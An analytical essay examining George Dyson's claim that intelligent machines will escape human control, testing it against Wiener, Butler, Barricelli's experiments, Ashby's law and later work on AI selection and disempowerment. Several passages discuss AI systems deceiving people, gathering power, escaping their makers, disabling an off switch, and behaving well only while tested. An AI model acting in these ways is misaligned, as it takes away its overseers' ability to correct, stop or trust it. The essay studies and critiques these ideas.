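# George Dyson's argument that intelligent machines will escape human control

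## Who George Dyson is and what he claims about control

George Dyson (born 1953) is an American historian of technology. Since 1997 he has argued that machine intelligence evolves as much as people design it, and that people will not keep control of it. He comes to the subject from outside AI research. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing *Analogia*, calls him "an independent historian of technology". According to Edge, an online salon for scientists and writers, he never finished high school, though he holds an honorary doctorate from the University of Victoria. His father was the physicist Freeman Dyson. Before he wrote about computers, he lived for three years in a tree house in British Columbia and designed Aleut-style kayaks. Dyson (2019) says "I'm not a scientist" and describes himself as someone who tells stories in *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, the transcript of an Edge meeting.

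In the book *Darwin among the Machines* (1997), Dyson retold the history of computing from Thomas Hobbes to John von Neumann and argued that programs and networks were together becoming a place where evolution could happen. That book is about digital networks, but in *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name* (2015), a short answer to Edge's question about thinking machines, he told readers to worry less about digital computers controlling them and more about analog ones. He then published two essays on Edge in 2019, *Childhood's End* on 1 January and *The Third Law* on 12 February, followed by the book *Analogia: The Emergence of Technology Beyond Programmable Control* in August 2020.

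### Wiener's warning

Dyson traces the worry about control to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. By Dyson's account, Wiener warned in 1949 that machines could escape human control, at a time when stored-program computers were only just coming into use. Dyson does not name the text, but it is most likely *The Machine Age* (1949), an essay Wiener wrote for the *New York Times*. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, an editor turned down two drafts and asked Wiener to combine them. Wiener declined, and the essay sat in an archive for about six decades. His book *Cybernetics* had raised similar fears in 1948.

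The warning had two parts. The first was that a machine will do what people ask of it, which may not be what they ought to have asked. The second was that a machine that learns will change its behavior with experience, so any independence its makers give it is also "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", in the words of an excerpt in Vice. Only the second is a loss of control in Dyson's sense, since even a perfectly obedient machine could do harm in the first way.

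Dyson says the warning seemed refuted because early computers needed constant human supervision. They did only what a programmer's instructions specified, so whoever wrote the instructions was in charge. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote a well-known checkers program, put this view to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*).

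Samuel was answering Wiener (1960), *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which had used checkers as evidence for the opposite view. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up features of the resulting position, such as pieces gained or freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. A learning program also looks back over past games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and plays on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. The programmer also wrote the rule for adjusting the weights, as Samuel could fairly reply, but had not chosen the winning weights and could not have predicted the play.

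This exchange challenges Dyson's account of the history. He writes that debate about autonomous machines stayed tied to debate about digital ones, which showed little real autonomy, and he asks what happens if "something else" is now taking over from digital computing. But Wiener's checkers player was an ordinary digital computer running an ordinary program. If it had already escaped its programmer's full control by 1960, then learning was enough to cause this without a new kind of computing. That would support Dyson's conclusion that machines will escape human control, but weaken his explanation of why.

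### Digital and analog computing

Dyson's explanation depends on his own definitions of digital and analog computing. Digital computing deals with whole numbers, strings of binary symbols and deterministic logic, and treats time as a series of separate steps. Analog computing deals with quantities that vary continuously, including time.

His example is finding the middle of a road. The digital method is to measure the width in some unit and divide by two. If the road is 731 centimeters wide and the ruler has only centimeter marks, the middle falls between 365 and 366, and the answer has to be one or the other. A finer ruler reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The analog method is to stretch a string across the road and then fold it in half. The fold marks the middle without using any numbers, so the result isn't limited by the size of a unit.

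Dyson acknowledges in *The Third Law* that "there is no precise distinction between analog and digital computing." In *The Leibniz Archipelago*, the opening chapter of *Analogia*, available on Macmillan's site, he calls the differences "fundamental but not absolute". A tree, for example, responds continuously to sun and water but also adds a separate ring each year.

At the 2019 Edge meeting, the computer designer W. Daniel Hillis objected that the choice between continuous and discrete signals is an engineering trick for coping with noise and has no bearing on what a machine can think. The physicist Seth Lloyd added that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had settled the matter by showing that a continuous signal with noise, limited power and limited bandwidth carries only a finite number of bits. Shannon's theorem also applies to the string, which stretches and has thickness.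 If the fold locates the middle of a seven-meter road to the nearest millimeter, it picks out one of about 7,000 positions, which is roughly 13 bits. Asked if he was making too much of the distinction, Dyson replied, "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it."

But most of his argument rests on a second criterion. In analog computing, he writes, "complexity resides in network topology, not in code". A programmer can read a digital program line by line and change a line, but a brain's behavior comes from what connects to what, and how strongly, so there is no line to change. By this test, a system built entirely from digital parts can count as analog. Dyson's best illustration is a live traffic map, which a company gives drivers in exchange for their speed and location. When drivers see a jam and turn off, the traffic shifts and the map changes, which affects the route the next drivers take.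 The code in each phone is simple and fully digital, but none of it contains the pattern of traffic across the city.

Neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems, fit the second criterion much better than the first. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs improve on some measure. Engineers write the training procedure but not the rules that the trained network ends up following. Dyson was cautious about such networks. In *The Third Law*, he describes most of them as digital simulations and looks to new chips for genuine ones. Anyone who applies his argument to a current language model is therefore relying on his point about connections, not the one about continuous quantities.

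### What "control" means

Dyson thinks control is real and is changing hands, and that we are mistaken about who or what has it. In *Childhood's End*, he writes that we imagine individuals or individual algorithms are still behind the curtain, and that "We are fooling ourselves." "Analog is back," he writes in *The Third Law*, "and its nature is to assume control." People sometimes sum up his view as "control is an illusion", but his claim is narrower.

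The word covers at least four different abilities, and he does not keep them apart.

The form of control Dyson discusses most is programmable control, in which someone decides what a machine does by writing the steps it follows. Once, he says, "those who wrote the instructions controlled the machines". Then people could no longer write enough code to meet demand, programs began copying themselves, and machines began giving instructions to other machines. *Childhood's End* closes with machines "whose nature is beyond programmable control". He has been explicit and consistent on this point since 2019.

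He also thinks people are losing their understanding of the systems they build. The opening chapter of *Analogia* describes a world of technologies that people "no longer control or fully understand". Dyson is right to list the two separately, since a person can have one without the other. Most drivers can control a car but could not explain its gearbox, and an astronomer who understands an orbit exactly cannot change it.

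Steering means changing what a system does through its incentives, training, inputs or limits, without writing or understanding all its workings. Dyson's evidence on steering is mixed. He writes that it is hard to find anyone with "their hands on the wheel" and that "No one is at the controls." Yet in the same essay he describes new gatekeepers who "rule a growing sector of the world" by controlling the flow of information, which is steering on a large scale. In his traffic map example, no one dictates the route of each car, but the company decides which roads the map displays and how it estimates delays. A change to either would send thousands of drivers another way. Dyson has shown that the traffic has no central plan, but not that no one can influence it.

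Wiener is much more useful than Dyson on whether people could stop a machine. He compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which patients' muscles work but they cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. Similarly, an off switch does not help people who find out too late that they should use it. Wiener imagined the owner of an automatic bottle factory who could halt production on any day but goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have. Dyson offers nothing so specific in the two 2019 essays. He writes of powers that "escape into the wild" and of people building a machine that controls them, which suggests something hard to switch off, but he never explains what would prevent people from doing so.

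Dyson argues at length for the loss of programmable control, and he has a fair case that people are losing their understanding of machines. He also asserts that people are losing the ability to steer machines, though some of his own evidence contradicts this. He at most implies that they are losing the ability to stop them. These differences matter for any comparison with alignment, the research effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend and remain correctable. Alignment researchers work on systems whose detailed behavior nobody wrote, so they would readily concede the loss of programmable control and work on understanding, steering and stopping the systems.

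### The three claims

Dyson's position comes apart into three claims:

1. Evolution favors the machines. Dyson takes this idea from the Victorian writer Samuel Butler. "But nature, I suspect, is on the side of machines," as Dyson (1998) put it in the British edition of *Darwin Among the Machines*. The "I suspect" is accurate, since this is a conjecture from history and analogy.
2. Intelligent systems lie beyond programmable control. Dyson supports this with observations about brains and large networks, and with three principles that he calls laws of artificial intelligence.
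3. No proof can make AI safe. Dyson dismisses "provably good" AI as a myth, and writes that our relationship with true AI will always be "a matter of faith, not proof".

People have misunderstood what Dyson means by "faith" in AI. When he said at the 2019 meeting that he had faith in it, Caroline Jones asked if he meant that people should trust it to organize itself benignly. "No," he answered. He meant that he believed, without proof, that real machine intelligence exists or could exist. He added that he was "more suspicious than Norbert Wiener", who, in Dyson's description, feared handing such systems over to corporations. In *The Third Law*, "faith" concerns whether a machine will behave well, since the word comes directly after the remark about provably good AI. Together, the two passages suggest that Dyson expects people to depend on machines without any guarantee, and that he doesn't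 find this reassuring.

Each claim could also be true without the others. Something very like the second claim is true of a sheepdog, since nobody programs it or can fully explain what goes on in its brain. Nobody can prove that it will never bite, either, but shepherds still control sheepdogs through breeding, training and fences. Dyson comes close to this comparison when he says that "domesticated AI", the kind people are trying to sell, does not interest him, and that "wild AI" does. To show that a machine nobody programmed is one nobody can control, he needs some pressure that keeps making such systems wild faster than people can breed, train and fence them. Of his three claims, only the one about evolution could supply that pressure.

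## Why Dyson thinks nature favors the machines

In the preface to *Darwin Among the Machines*, Dyson describes evolution as a game with "three players at the table: human beings, nature, and machines." He says he is "firmly on the side of nature", but suspects that nature is on the side of the machines. Richard Mateosian, who reviewed the book for *IEEE Micro* in August 1997, quoted this passage as a central idea, though he was not sure the book had an identifiable thesis.

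Dyson's suggestion that nature favors the machines is a metaphor for evolution. Living things evolved because some left more copies of themselves than others. The idea that machines could evolve in the same way is older than computers. Dyson thinks this process now acts on machines and code, which change much faster than animals do, and that it could lead them to surpass us.

### Butler's letter

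On 13 June 1863, *The Press* in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". Its author was Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old sheep farmer who had read *On the Origin of Species* soon after he emigrated. In the letter, which appears in Project Gutenberg's *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life alongside animals and plants. He described watches as descendants of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and guessed that they might one day drive clocks to extinction. He wrote that people were giving machines more power to regulate themselves every day, and that this power would eventually do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. He predicted that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and that machines would treat us kindly because they needed us.

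Butler thought machines evolved with human help. Among machines, he wrote, "subservience to the use of man" had played the part that natural selection plays among plants and animals. People kept the machines they found useful and dropped the rest. They also built every new one, and Butler thought machines that could reproduce unaided were a remote prospect. He worried instead that people's own interests led them to spend more and more of their lives tending and improving machines. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if readers thought this impossible, it proved "that our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

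It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant it. In 1865 he wrote in the same newspaper that it was a mistake to treat machines as living rivals, and called them extra limbs people had added to their bodies. He returned to the idea of machines as rivals in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machines. In the preface to a revised edition, he recalled that the 1863 letter was the first part of the book he wrote. But he told Darwin, in a letter catalogued as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, that the theory was "obviously absurd" and that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had put it in the novel to show "how easy it is to be plausible" with a little ingenuity and distortion.

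Dyson takes the idea more seriously than that. In the opening chapter of *Analogia*, on Macmillan's site, he calls *Erewhon* "prophetic". He reports that Butler, in notes for a sequel, warned that the machines might have God and Darwin on their side, so the line in Dyson's preface may well echo Butler. A joke can contain a good argument, but Butler's joke was about how far analogy can be used to support an absurd conclusion, and most of Dyson's case for machine evolution is analogy.

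### Barricelli's experiments

Dyson's closest thing to a test of the idea is the work of Nils Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian mathematician who came to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the spring of 1953. Barricelli used the institute's computer to study symbiogenesis, the theory that complex organisms arose when simpler ones joined together, as an alga and a fungus do in a lichen. Dyson (1997) describes this work in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, a book excerpt published by Edge.

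The computer's memory held 40,960 bits, about five kilobytes. Barricelli used a tenth of it for a ring of 512 cells. Each cell was either empty or held an 8-bit number, which he called a gene. He drew playing cards from a shuffled deck to get random starting numbers. The computer then applied the same rules to every cell to produce a new generation, and repeated this for thousands of generations.

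The reproduction rules sent each number to a new cell. Which cell depended on the positions and values of certain numbers in the current generation. Barricelli wrote the rules so that a number could multiply only when different numbers were present. In a simplified version, suppose cell 100 holds a 5. In the next generation the 5 moves five places along, to cell 105. If cell 105 was empty, there is still only one 5. If it held a 3, the computer also puts a second 5 three places along from the starting point, in cell 103. Separate mutation rules decided what happened when different numbers landed on the same cell.

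The numbers soon formed groups that reproduced together as a pattern. Barricelli reported that some patterns could repair themselves after he removed a few of their numbers, and that two patterns could cross to produce a new one. Most of the new varieties that spread came from crossing, although mutations were much more common.

Parasites appeared too, including single numbers that multiplied at the expense of larger patterns. In the first runs they reproduced so fast that they overwhelmed the complex patterns and stopped evolution. Barricelli changed the rules so that no parasite could reproduce more than once per generation. In other runs a single variety filled the ring within a few hundred generations, after which collisions produced nothing new and evolution stopped. To avoid this, he used different mutation rules in different parts of the ring and swapped stretches of numbers between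 parallel runs every 200 or 500 generations.

The runs showed that copying, variation and selection in a computer's memory can produce patterns that nobody designed, but not that the process leads to intelligence or even keeps going. Barricelli concluded that no amount of mutation would turn his numbers into "anything more complex than plain numbers". Dyson (2000) explained in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a speech at Wake Forest University, that the numbers had to stand for some kind of action.

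Barricelli therefore made the patterns stand for moves in Tac-Tix, a simple game on a six-by-six board, and let the better players leave more offspring. He estimated that the patterns might need 10,000 generations, or about 80 hours on an IBM 704, to play better than a person in their first few games. In 1963, on a larger computer in Manchester, they reached that level for a short time and then got no better. Barricelli attributed this to limits on program size and machine time.

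Dyson rightly points out that code now has vastly more room than Barricelli could give it. But Barricelli's runs also show that a system can evolve and still be under someone's control, a lesson Dyson doesn't draw. When Barricelli left the patterns alone, selection favored crude parasites or static uniformity, and evolution resumed only when he changed the rules. He had not written the patterns and could not have predicted them, but he steered them by changing the conditions under which they competed.

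### The argument and the four epochs

Dyson never sets out his evolutionary argument in steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. People and computers copy machines and code, with variations.
2. The versions that spread are the ones that survive, whether or not they serve people.
3. People and machines come to depend on each other.
4. So influence over what happens next moves to the machines.

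In *Analogia*, Dyson presents this argument as a history of four epochs. In the preindustrial epoch people had only what they could make by hand, and nature was in control. In the industrial epoch machine tools began making other machines, and nature started to fall under mechanical control. In the third epoch digital codes, at first on punched cards and paper tape, began making copies of themselves, as only living things had done before. The fourth, he thinks, began so gradually that almost no one noticed. In this epoch, he says, machines and nature take each other's side, and people are "still in the loop but no longer in control."

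Dyson's epochs arrange history but don't explain why one gives way to the next. They do make the loss of control seem less strange. Dyson calls the fourth epoch a return to the first, and if he is right, people have lived without control for most of their history and got by. But the comparison is limited because machines, unlike storms and rivers, get better at human jobs from one year to the next.

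### Who does the selecting

People and computers clearly copy code with variations. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, includes an 1860 passage in which the American botanist Asa Gray compared natural selection to the improvement of boats. "If boats could engender", Gray wrote, they would pass on their variations as cattle do. Code comes close to this because computers can copy programs easily. Dyson considers the objection that software doesn't reproduce by itself because people design and copy it. He answers that software corresponds to DNA, which also needs a host to copy it. This is a good answer about copying, but it doesn't address design. Programmers usually change a program to make it do something, whereas mutations in wild DNA have no purpose.

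What spreads survives, almost by definition, but it need not serve people. Computer viruses are an obvious example, but Dyson's history of programming languages and operating systems is a better one. Languages that ran on many machines did well, as did machines that ran the successful languages, while machines tied to languages that fell out of use disappeared. IBM's OS/360 operating system hardly grew spontaneously, since it took five thousand programmer-years to write and debug. But once customers had built their own programs on such a system, they could not easily leave it, even for something better.

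Still, people do most of the selecting. Andrew Leonard, who interviewed Dyson for Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997), summed up the process as "What works survives; what doesn't gets deleted, either by us or on its own." Whether this process favors the machines depends largely on how often people do the deleting. Dogs evolved too, but they spread because they suited people. Breeders chose which dogs had puppies, and they were unlikely to choose one that bit its owner.

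The leading AI models resemble dogs in this respect. In 1997 Dyson expected intelligence to emerge from pieces of code that moved around the internet and combined, helped by languages such as Java. Instead, companies built the models. They chose the training data, decided what counted as success, paid for the computers and tested the results before release. In his Wake Forest speech, Dyson correctly predicted that no engineer would program the whole of an artificial intelligence. He also predicted that it would evolve by natural processes, but these models did not develop unnoticed on the internet.

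By 2019 Dyson had set aside such "domesticated" systems and was looking for wild ones. The science fiction writer David Brin thinks they have arrived. In *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, Brin (2026) claims that some AI agents are already escaping from the companies that made them and reproducing. That would be a serious failure of control, but the agents would be evolving only if their copies differed from one another and some outlasted the rest without anyone choosing them. Brin complains that nobody is breeding "dogs" to hold off the "wolves". He wants AIs to compete under well-defined incentives, which is close to what Barricelli did when he kept the competition running and changed its rules.

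Dyson is more convincing about how people and machines depend on each other. He told Leonard that the internet "wouldn't function for a minute" without the people at their desks, and few banks or hospitals would now function for long without computers. Lynn Margulis, a biologist who championed the theory that complex cells began as partnerships between simpler ones, supported him in Times Higher Education's *Perfection in grenade throwing* (1998), agreeing with him and Butler that life and machines evolve together.

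But mutual dependence doesn't determine who gains influence. People and wheat have depended on each other for thousands of years. Wheat is a great success by Darwin's measure, since it covers much of the world's farmland, but it doesn't make decisions. Machines differ because people let them make decisions. To reach his conclusion, Dyson needs to explain why people would keep doing so even when it no longer suited them, and Butler's letter, Barricelli's numbers and the four epochs don't explain this.

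### Competition among the selectors

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, offered such a reason in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He accepted that companies and armies choose which AIs to build and use, but argued that competition limits their choices, just as a dog breeder whose customers all want fierce dogs has to breed fierce dogs or go out of business. Suppose a retailer gains customers by letting an AI set prices and order stock without waiting for a manager's approval. Its rivals have to do the same or lose business. As this repeats, the AIs that remain in use are the ones that get results with the least supervision. Hendrycks expected them to include systems that deceive people or gather power when that helps them get results.

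Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object, in *The Selfish Machine?*, that this is closer to domestication than to natural selection, and that people can select AIs for obedience. The retailer doesn't want a system that cheats the retailer. They agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous. Their objection is a good one where buyers can tell an obedient system from one that only seems obedient, though the retailer may not mind a system that cheats its customers. Where buyers can't tell the difference, competition rewards the system that seems obedient at the lowest cost.

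*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence even if no AI deceives anyone or tries to take over. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. The more of these roles AIs can fill, the less companies and governments need people. A government that lives on oil money can ignore its citizens more easily than one that lives on their taxes, and a government that lived on the output of AIs might do the same. The economy, the state and culture also shape one another, so people who lose influence over one find it harder to defend their influence over the others.

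The argument doesn't rule out people organizing against the danger. They would still have votes and property, and could use obedient AIs to see it coming. Voters could, for instance, tax the output of AIs and share out the money. But this would take many people, and probably many countries, acting together even though each had something to gain by holding back. The argument also relies on a forecast that AIs will replace most human labor.

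Both papers improve on Dyson by explaining why the people doing the selecting might be unable to stop. They also make the outcome seem less inevitable, because if the pressure comes from competition among companies and states, a rule that binds all of them removes the disadvantage of being careful. Such rules are hard to agree on and enforce, but evolution doesn't make them impossible.

### Dependence

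Dyson later worried less about machines winning a contest than about what happens to people who rely on them. Here too he follows Butler, who asked in the chapters of *Erewhon* called *The Book of the Machines* whether man might become "a sort of parasite upon the machines", an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". Some ants guard aphids and feed on the sweet liquid the aphids produce. The aphids are safe, but they cannot control where the colony goes. Butler also imagined that machines would make bodily strength matter so little that the human body would waste away, but Dyson is more concerned about the mind.

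Dyson has long warned that human intelligence could waste away. Leonard's 1997 article described this as the real danger, and Dyson told students at Wake Forest much the same in 2000. He said that people learn most of their intelligence from culture, and that it could "very quickly start to atrophy" if life became too easy.

Dyson discussed the subject again with Christopher Michel, who photographed him and wrote the National Academies' profile *George Dyson*. The profile is undated, but Michel visited in April, probably in 2025, since a photograph of Dyson in his workshop is from that year. By Michel's account, Dyson worries less about the usual apocalyptic scenarios than about "Good AI", which works so well that people gradually hand over their judgment and even their curiosity.

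This worry doesn't depend on the rest of the evolutionary argument. It applies to domesticated AI as much as to wild AI, and more to a helpful system than to a hostile one, since people don't hand their judgment to something they distrust. Dyson offers no measurements to show that this is happening, and handing over a task, such as long division, is not always a loss. But people need judgment to check the machines' work. If they gave it up, they would be in the position Wiener feared, where they could still switch a machine off but wouldn't know when to do it.

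## Why Dyson thinks intelligent systems cannot be programmed to obey

Dyson's evolutionary argument is about where machines are heading, but he also argues that some systems already run without anyone programming what they do. His main example is the live traffic map, which tracks traffic and redirects it. Dyson calls this "a fully decentralized control system" because it contains no controlling model "except the system itself". An engineer who times a city's traffic lights works from a plan of how cars should flow, whereas nobody has such a plan for the drivers who follow the map.

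*Childhood's End* describes search engines and social networks in the same way, and concludes that such models "are no longer models". A search engine starts as a weighted map of how the world's information connects and ends up shaping what things mean to people. A social network starts as a record of who knows whom at a small college and becomes the place where people conduct their friendships.

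Dyson is right about the feedback, but the company that runs the map can still steer traffic with a small change to it. Suppose the map offers two routes across town, one of 20 minutes and one of 22, and the company adds a three-minute penalty to any route that passes a school. If only the faster route passes one, it drops to second place and most drivers take the other. A new jam may form somewhere unexpected, but the company can see it and adjust the penalty. Its power is limited, because a map that often sends drivers the slow way will lose them to a rival.

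In one of Dyson's own examples, people controlled the system by changing how it ranked flights and by regulating its owner. He describes Sabre, an airline reservation system that grew out of an American air-defense network, as a map of available seats that began to control where airliners would fly. But American Airlines owned Sabre and listed its own flights ahead of its rivals' on travel agents' screens, and agents tended to book what they saw first. US regulators banned the practice in 1984.

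The social network is a weak example for another reason. In Dyson's account, it updates itself through free copies of a simple program that each member runs locally. But Facebook, which he seems to have in mind, stored its members' profiles in databases on its own servers, and its engineers wrote the rules for what each member saw. Those rules shaped the pattern of friendships, although nobody designed the pattern itself.

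### What survives of the analog argument

Dyson thinks these networks cannot be programmed because they are analog. At the 2019 Edge meeting, Hillis objected that Dyson was mixing up different senses of the word. "Analog" can mean that a signal is continuous, like the voltage in a wire. It can also mean that a device works by resembling what it computes, as a map resembles a landscape, or that a machine's procedure is built into its structure, with no separately stored program. These features need not occur together. For instance, a circuit can work by resemblance whether its signals are continuous or discrete.

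Dyson argued that even the smallest analog system has "the full power of the continuum", because a line still contains infinitely many points after it is cut in half. Hillis answered that cutting a real signal in half doubles the noise relative to the signal. Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist at MIT, added that in a given system, the size of the random fluctuations multiplied by the power consumed is constant, so halving the fluctuations takes twice the power, and unlimited precision would take unlimited power. Lloyd's point about Shannon also implied that a noisy signal carries only a finite amount of information. Dyson had already conceded that he was making "too much" of the distinction, and he offered no reply about noise.

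Hillis did agree that engineers had relied too heavily on digital methods, which use a lot of power, and that analog methods might perform better. Analog chips could therefore make AI much cheaper to run without enabling any kind of thought that is impossible on digital chips.

Dyson told the meeting that an analog control system has no program in which "you can change a bit here and get a different outcome". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, suggested that a system's organization matters more than whether it is analog or digital. On that reading, Dyson has a good point, because a system's behavior can come from learned connections that nobody wrote, whether voltages or stored numbers represent them.

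His forecast about hardware has been less accurate. In 2019 he contrasted digital simulations of neural networks with "actual neural networks" built directly in silicon, and expected drones, self-driving vehicles and phones to spur the development of chips for the latter. The leading models of 2026 are still simulations that run on digital chips. Dyson could cite in his defence his 2015 essay, where he allowed that thinking machines might be analog devices running as "higher-level processes on a substrate of digital components". A language model might already fit that description, in which case his argument never depended on the new chips.

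The difference matters for control because people can inspect and change a simulated network more easily than a brain. Its connections are numbers in a file. Engineers can copy the file exactly, stop the network in the middle of a calculation, run it again on the same input, and read or change any number. So they can change a bit and get a different outcome, but it is hard to know which of billions of numbers to change to get the outcome they want. Interpretability researchers have made some progress on this, but engineers mostly train the network further and test the result. Dyson is right that nobody can edit such a network as a programmer edits a program, but it doesn't follow that nobody can change what it does.

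### Ashby's law

Dyson names the first of his three laws of AI after the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby and states it as "any effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls". Ashby proved something narrower, but if Dyson's law were true, people could control a superhuman machine only by matching its complexity.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) treated regulation as a game. A disturbance occurs, and the regulator, which may be a person or a device, picks a response. A table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response gives the outcome. Good regulation means keeping the number of different outcomes small, ideally to the one people want.

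Ashby's basic version of the law has one condition, which is that no outcome appears twice in the same column. In other words, if the regulator always made the same response, different disturbances would always lead to different outcomes. The proof is short. Since an outcome can appear only once in each column, a regulator with four responses can make the same outcome follow from at most four disturbances. If there are 16 disturbances, there must be at least 16 ÷ 4 = 4 outcomes. Ashby called the number of possibilities "variety" and usually measured it in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number. Division then becomes subtraction:

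outcome variety ≥ disturbance variety − regulator variety

For example, suppose a current pushes a boat off course by anything from 0 to 15 degrees, in whole degrees. That makes 16 disturbances, or 4 bits. The rudder has four settings, or 2 bits, which correct the course by 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees. If the boat drifts by 7 degrees, the 4-degree setting leaves an error of 3. Whatever the drift, a good helmsman can limit the error to 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees. Those four outcomes amount to 2 bits, the minimum that the law allows. To hold the course perfectly, the helmsman would need 16 settings.

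Ashby's law is a theorem about how anyone can fill in a table. He wrote that it "owes nothing to experiment", so no invention will overturn it. He also used it to question how much a dictator can control. A regulator can do no more than the information passing through it allows, so he reckoned that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was "just 1 man-power", though he added that this claim still needed testing. The same limit applies to someone who tries to check every action of an AI that works faster than a person can read, which is probably the best use Dyson could make of the law.

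Dyson's version of Ashby's law is a much stronger claim, and it fails where Ashby's condition fails. Ashby gave the example of a tortoise's shell, which reduces all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing without responding to any of them. He showed that if each outcome can appear *k* times in a column, the minimum outcome variety falls by a further log *k*.

A working off switch is an extreme case. Pressing it stops the machine, whatever the machine was about to do. The equivalent on the boat is an anchor that holds in all 16 currents. Here *k* is 16 and log *k* is 4 bits, which cancels the whole variety of the disturbances, so one simple response is enough however complex the machine is. If the machine could disable the switch, the outcomes would vary again. People who want useful work from a machine also need more than a way to stop it, just as a boat needs more than an anchor to reach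 harbor.

Dyson is not alone in overstating the law. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety*, a dictionary entry, defines the law as requiring a regulator to have at least as much variety as the system it regulates. In a longer article on the same site, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn warn that a similar version "does not hold in general". Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in an environment far more varied than its behavior.

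The result closest to Dyson's wording came later, when Conant and Ashby (1970) proved in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that the simplest of the best possible regulators must be a model of what it regulates. By "model" they meant that each event in the system determines one action by the regulator. Many events can lead to the same action, so the model may be far cruder than the system. The theorem also covers only regulators that make outcomes as predictable as possible, and people can often get by with less predictable outcomes.

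Ashby also separated the person who chooses a goal from the device that achieves it. Someone who turns a thermostat's dial picks one of perhaps twenty temperatures and leaves the thermostat to deal with the weather. If the device regulates perfectly, the person has complete control of the outcome and needs only enough variety to choose among the goals. People could therefore direct machines more complex than themselves, provided the machines obey. Dyson doubts that an intelligent machine would, and Ashby's law can't be used to show otherwise, because Ashby assumed that the regulator must obey.

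Ashby also thought a system's complexity depends on the observer. In a 1973 passage reproduced in Improvisation Blog's *Does cybernetics understand complexity?* (2018), he wrote that a brain is complex to a neurophysiologist but simple to a butcher, who only has to tell it apart from about thirty other meats. That takes about five bits of information. If complexity depends on what someone needs to know, "as complex as the system it controls" means little until they say what they want to control.

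### Von Neumann's remark

Dyson attributes his second law to John von Neumann. According to this law, the defining feature of a complex system is that "it constitutes its own simplest behavioral description", so any attempt to describe its behavior more briefly makes things more complicated.

Von Neumann suggested something like this in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, but only as a possibility, which Dyson turned into a definition. Von Neumann was discussing how to describe what the visual brain does. A triangle with straight sides is easy to describe, but people also recognize triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their sides, or marked only by shading, and the description gets longer with each addition. A description of every visual resemblance that people notice might fill thousands of volumes, or millions. The shortest way to say what the visual brain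 does might therefore be to describe its wiring. Von Neumann wrote that it was "not at all certain" that this was wrong.

Dyson also left out the more hopeful parts of the lecture. Von Neumann said that people can always describe any particular piece of behavior completely in words, but he doubted that they could describe all of it together. He still believed that understanding very complicated automata would require a new kind of logical theory, and he did not think the search for one was hopeless.

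Even if Dyson's version is true, people can still know important things about a complex system. A long list of random numbers has no description shorter than the list, but anyone can check whether it contains a negative number. Von Neumann hinted that "some results in modern logic" supported his suspicion. The best-known result of this kind is Alan Turing's proof that no single method can predict, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. But people can and often do prove things about particular programs.

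### The third law and its loophole

According to the third law, a system simple enough to understand cannot behave intelligently, so any system that behaves intelligently is too complicated to understand.

This law is a conjecture, which Dyson neither proves nor derives from his other laws. Its best support is that nobody fully understands a brain or a large neural network, but that may only reflect how far research has got. The checkers program that Wiener described is an awkward case for the law, because anyone can follow how the program adds up the weighted features of a position, yet it learned to beat the person who wrote it. Dyson could reply that playing checkers well isn't intelligent behavior. But if he said the same about every machine people came to understand, he would make the law true by definition.

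The law also depends on what "understand" means, and is far more plausible for a whole system than for one of its properties. Nobody can follow everything that happens in a large neural network, but a bank may only want to know whether the network can send money without approval. The bank can prevent this by requiring a password that the network doesn't have. Honesty is much harder to check, because a system could be dishonest about almost anything.

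People can also control things they don't understand. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s without knowing how it made patients unconscious, and learned from experience how much to give and when to stop. But ether works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, and an intelligent machine may not. If it could recognize a test, it might behave well only until the test was over.

Dyson says the third law, which some people might find reassuring, has a loophole: "It is entirely possible to build something without understanding it." Brains, for example, evolved without anyone understanding them. So even if nobody can understand intelligence, somebody might still build a machine that surpasses ours.

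Machine learning supports Dyson's argument, because engineers can train a network without knowing what rules it will follow. They trained language models to predict the next word of a text, and discovered through testing that the models could also translate and do arithmetic. Dyson described the loophole in 2019, before most people had used a language model, and his argument about it has held up much better than his forecast about chips.

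Dyson goes too far when he adds that programmers and ethicists could never close this loophole, however closely they watched the algorithms. He is right that reading the training program is not enough, because the same program could produce a helpful network or a harmful one, depending on the examples engineers give it and how they score its answers. But people can also change the examples and the scoring, test the finished network and limit what it can access. They can do this without understanding the network, though they then can't be sure how it will behave in situations they didn't test.

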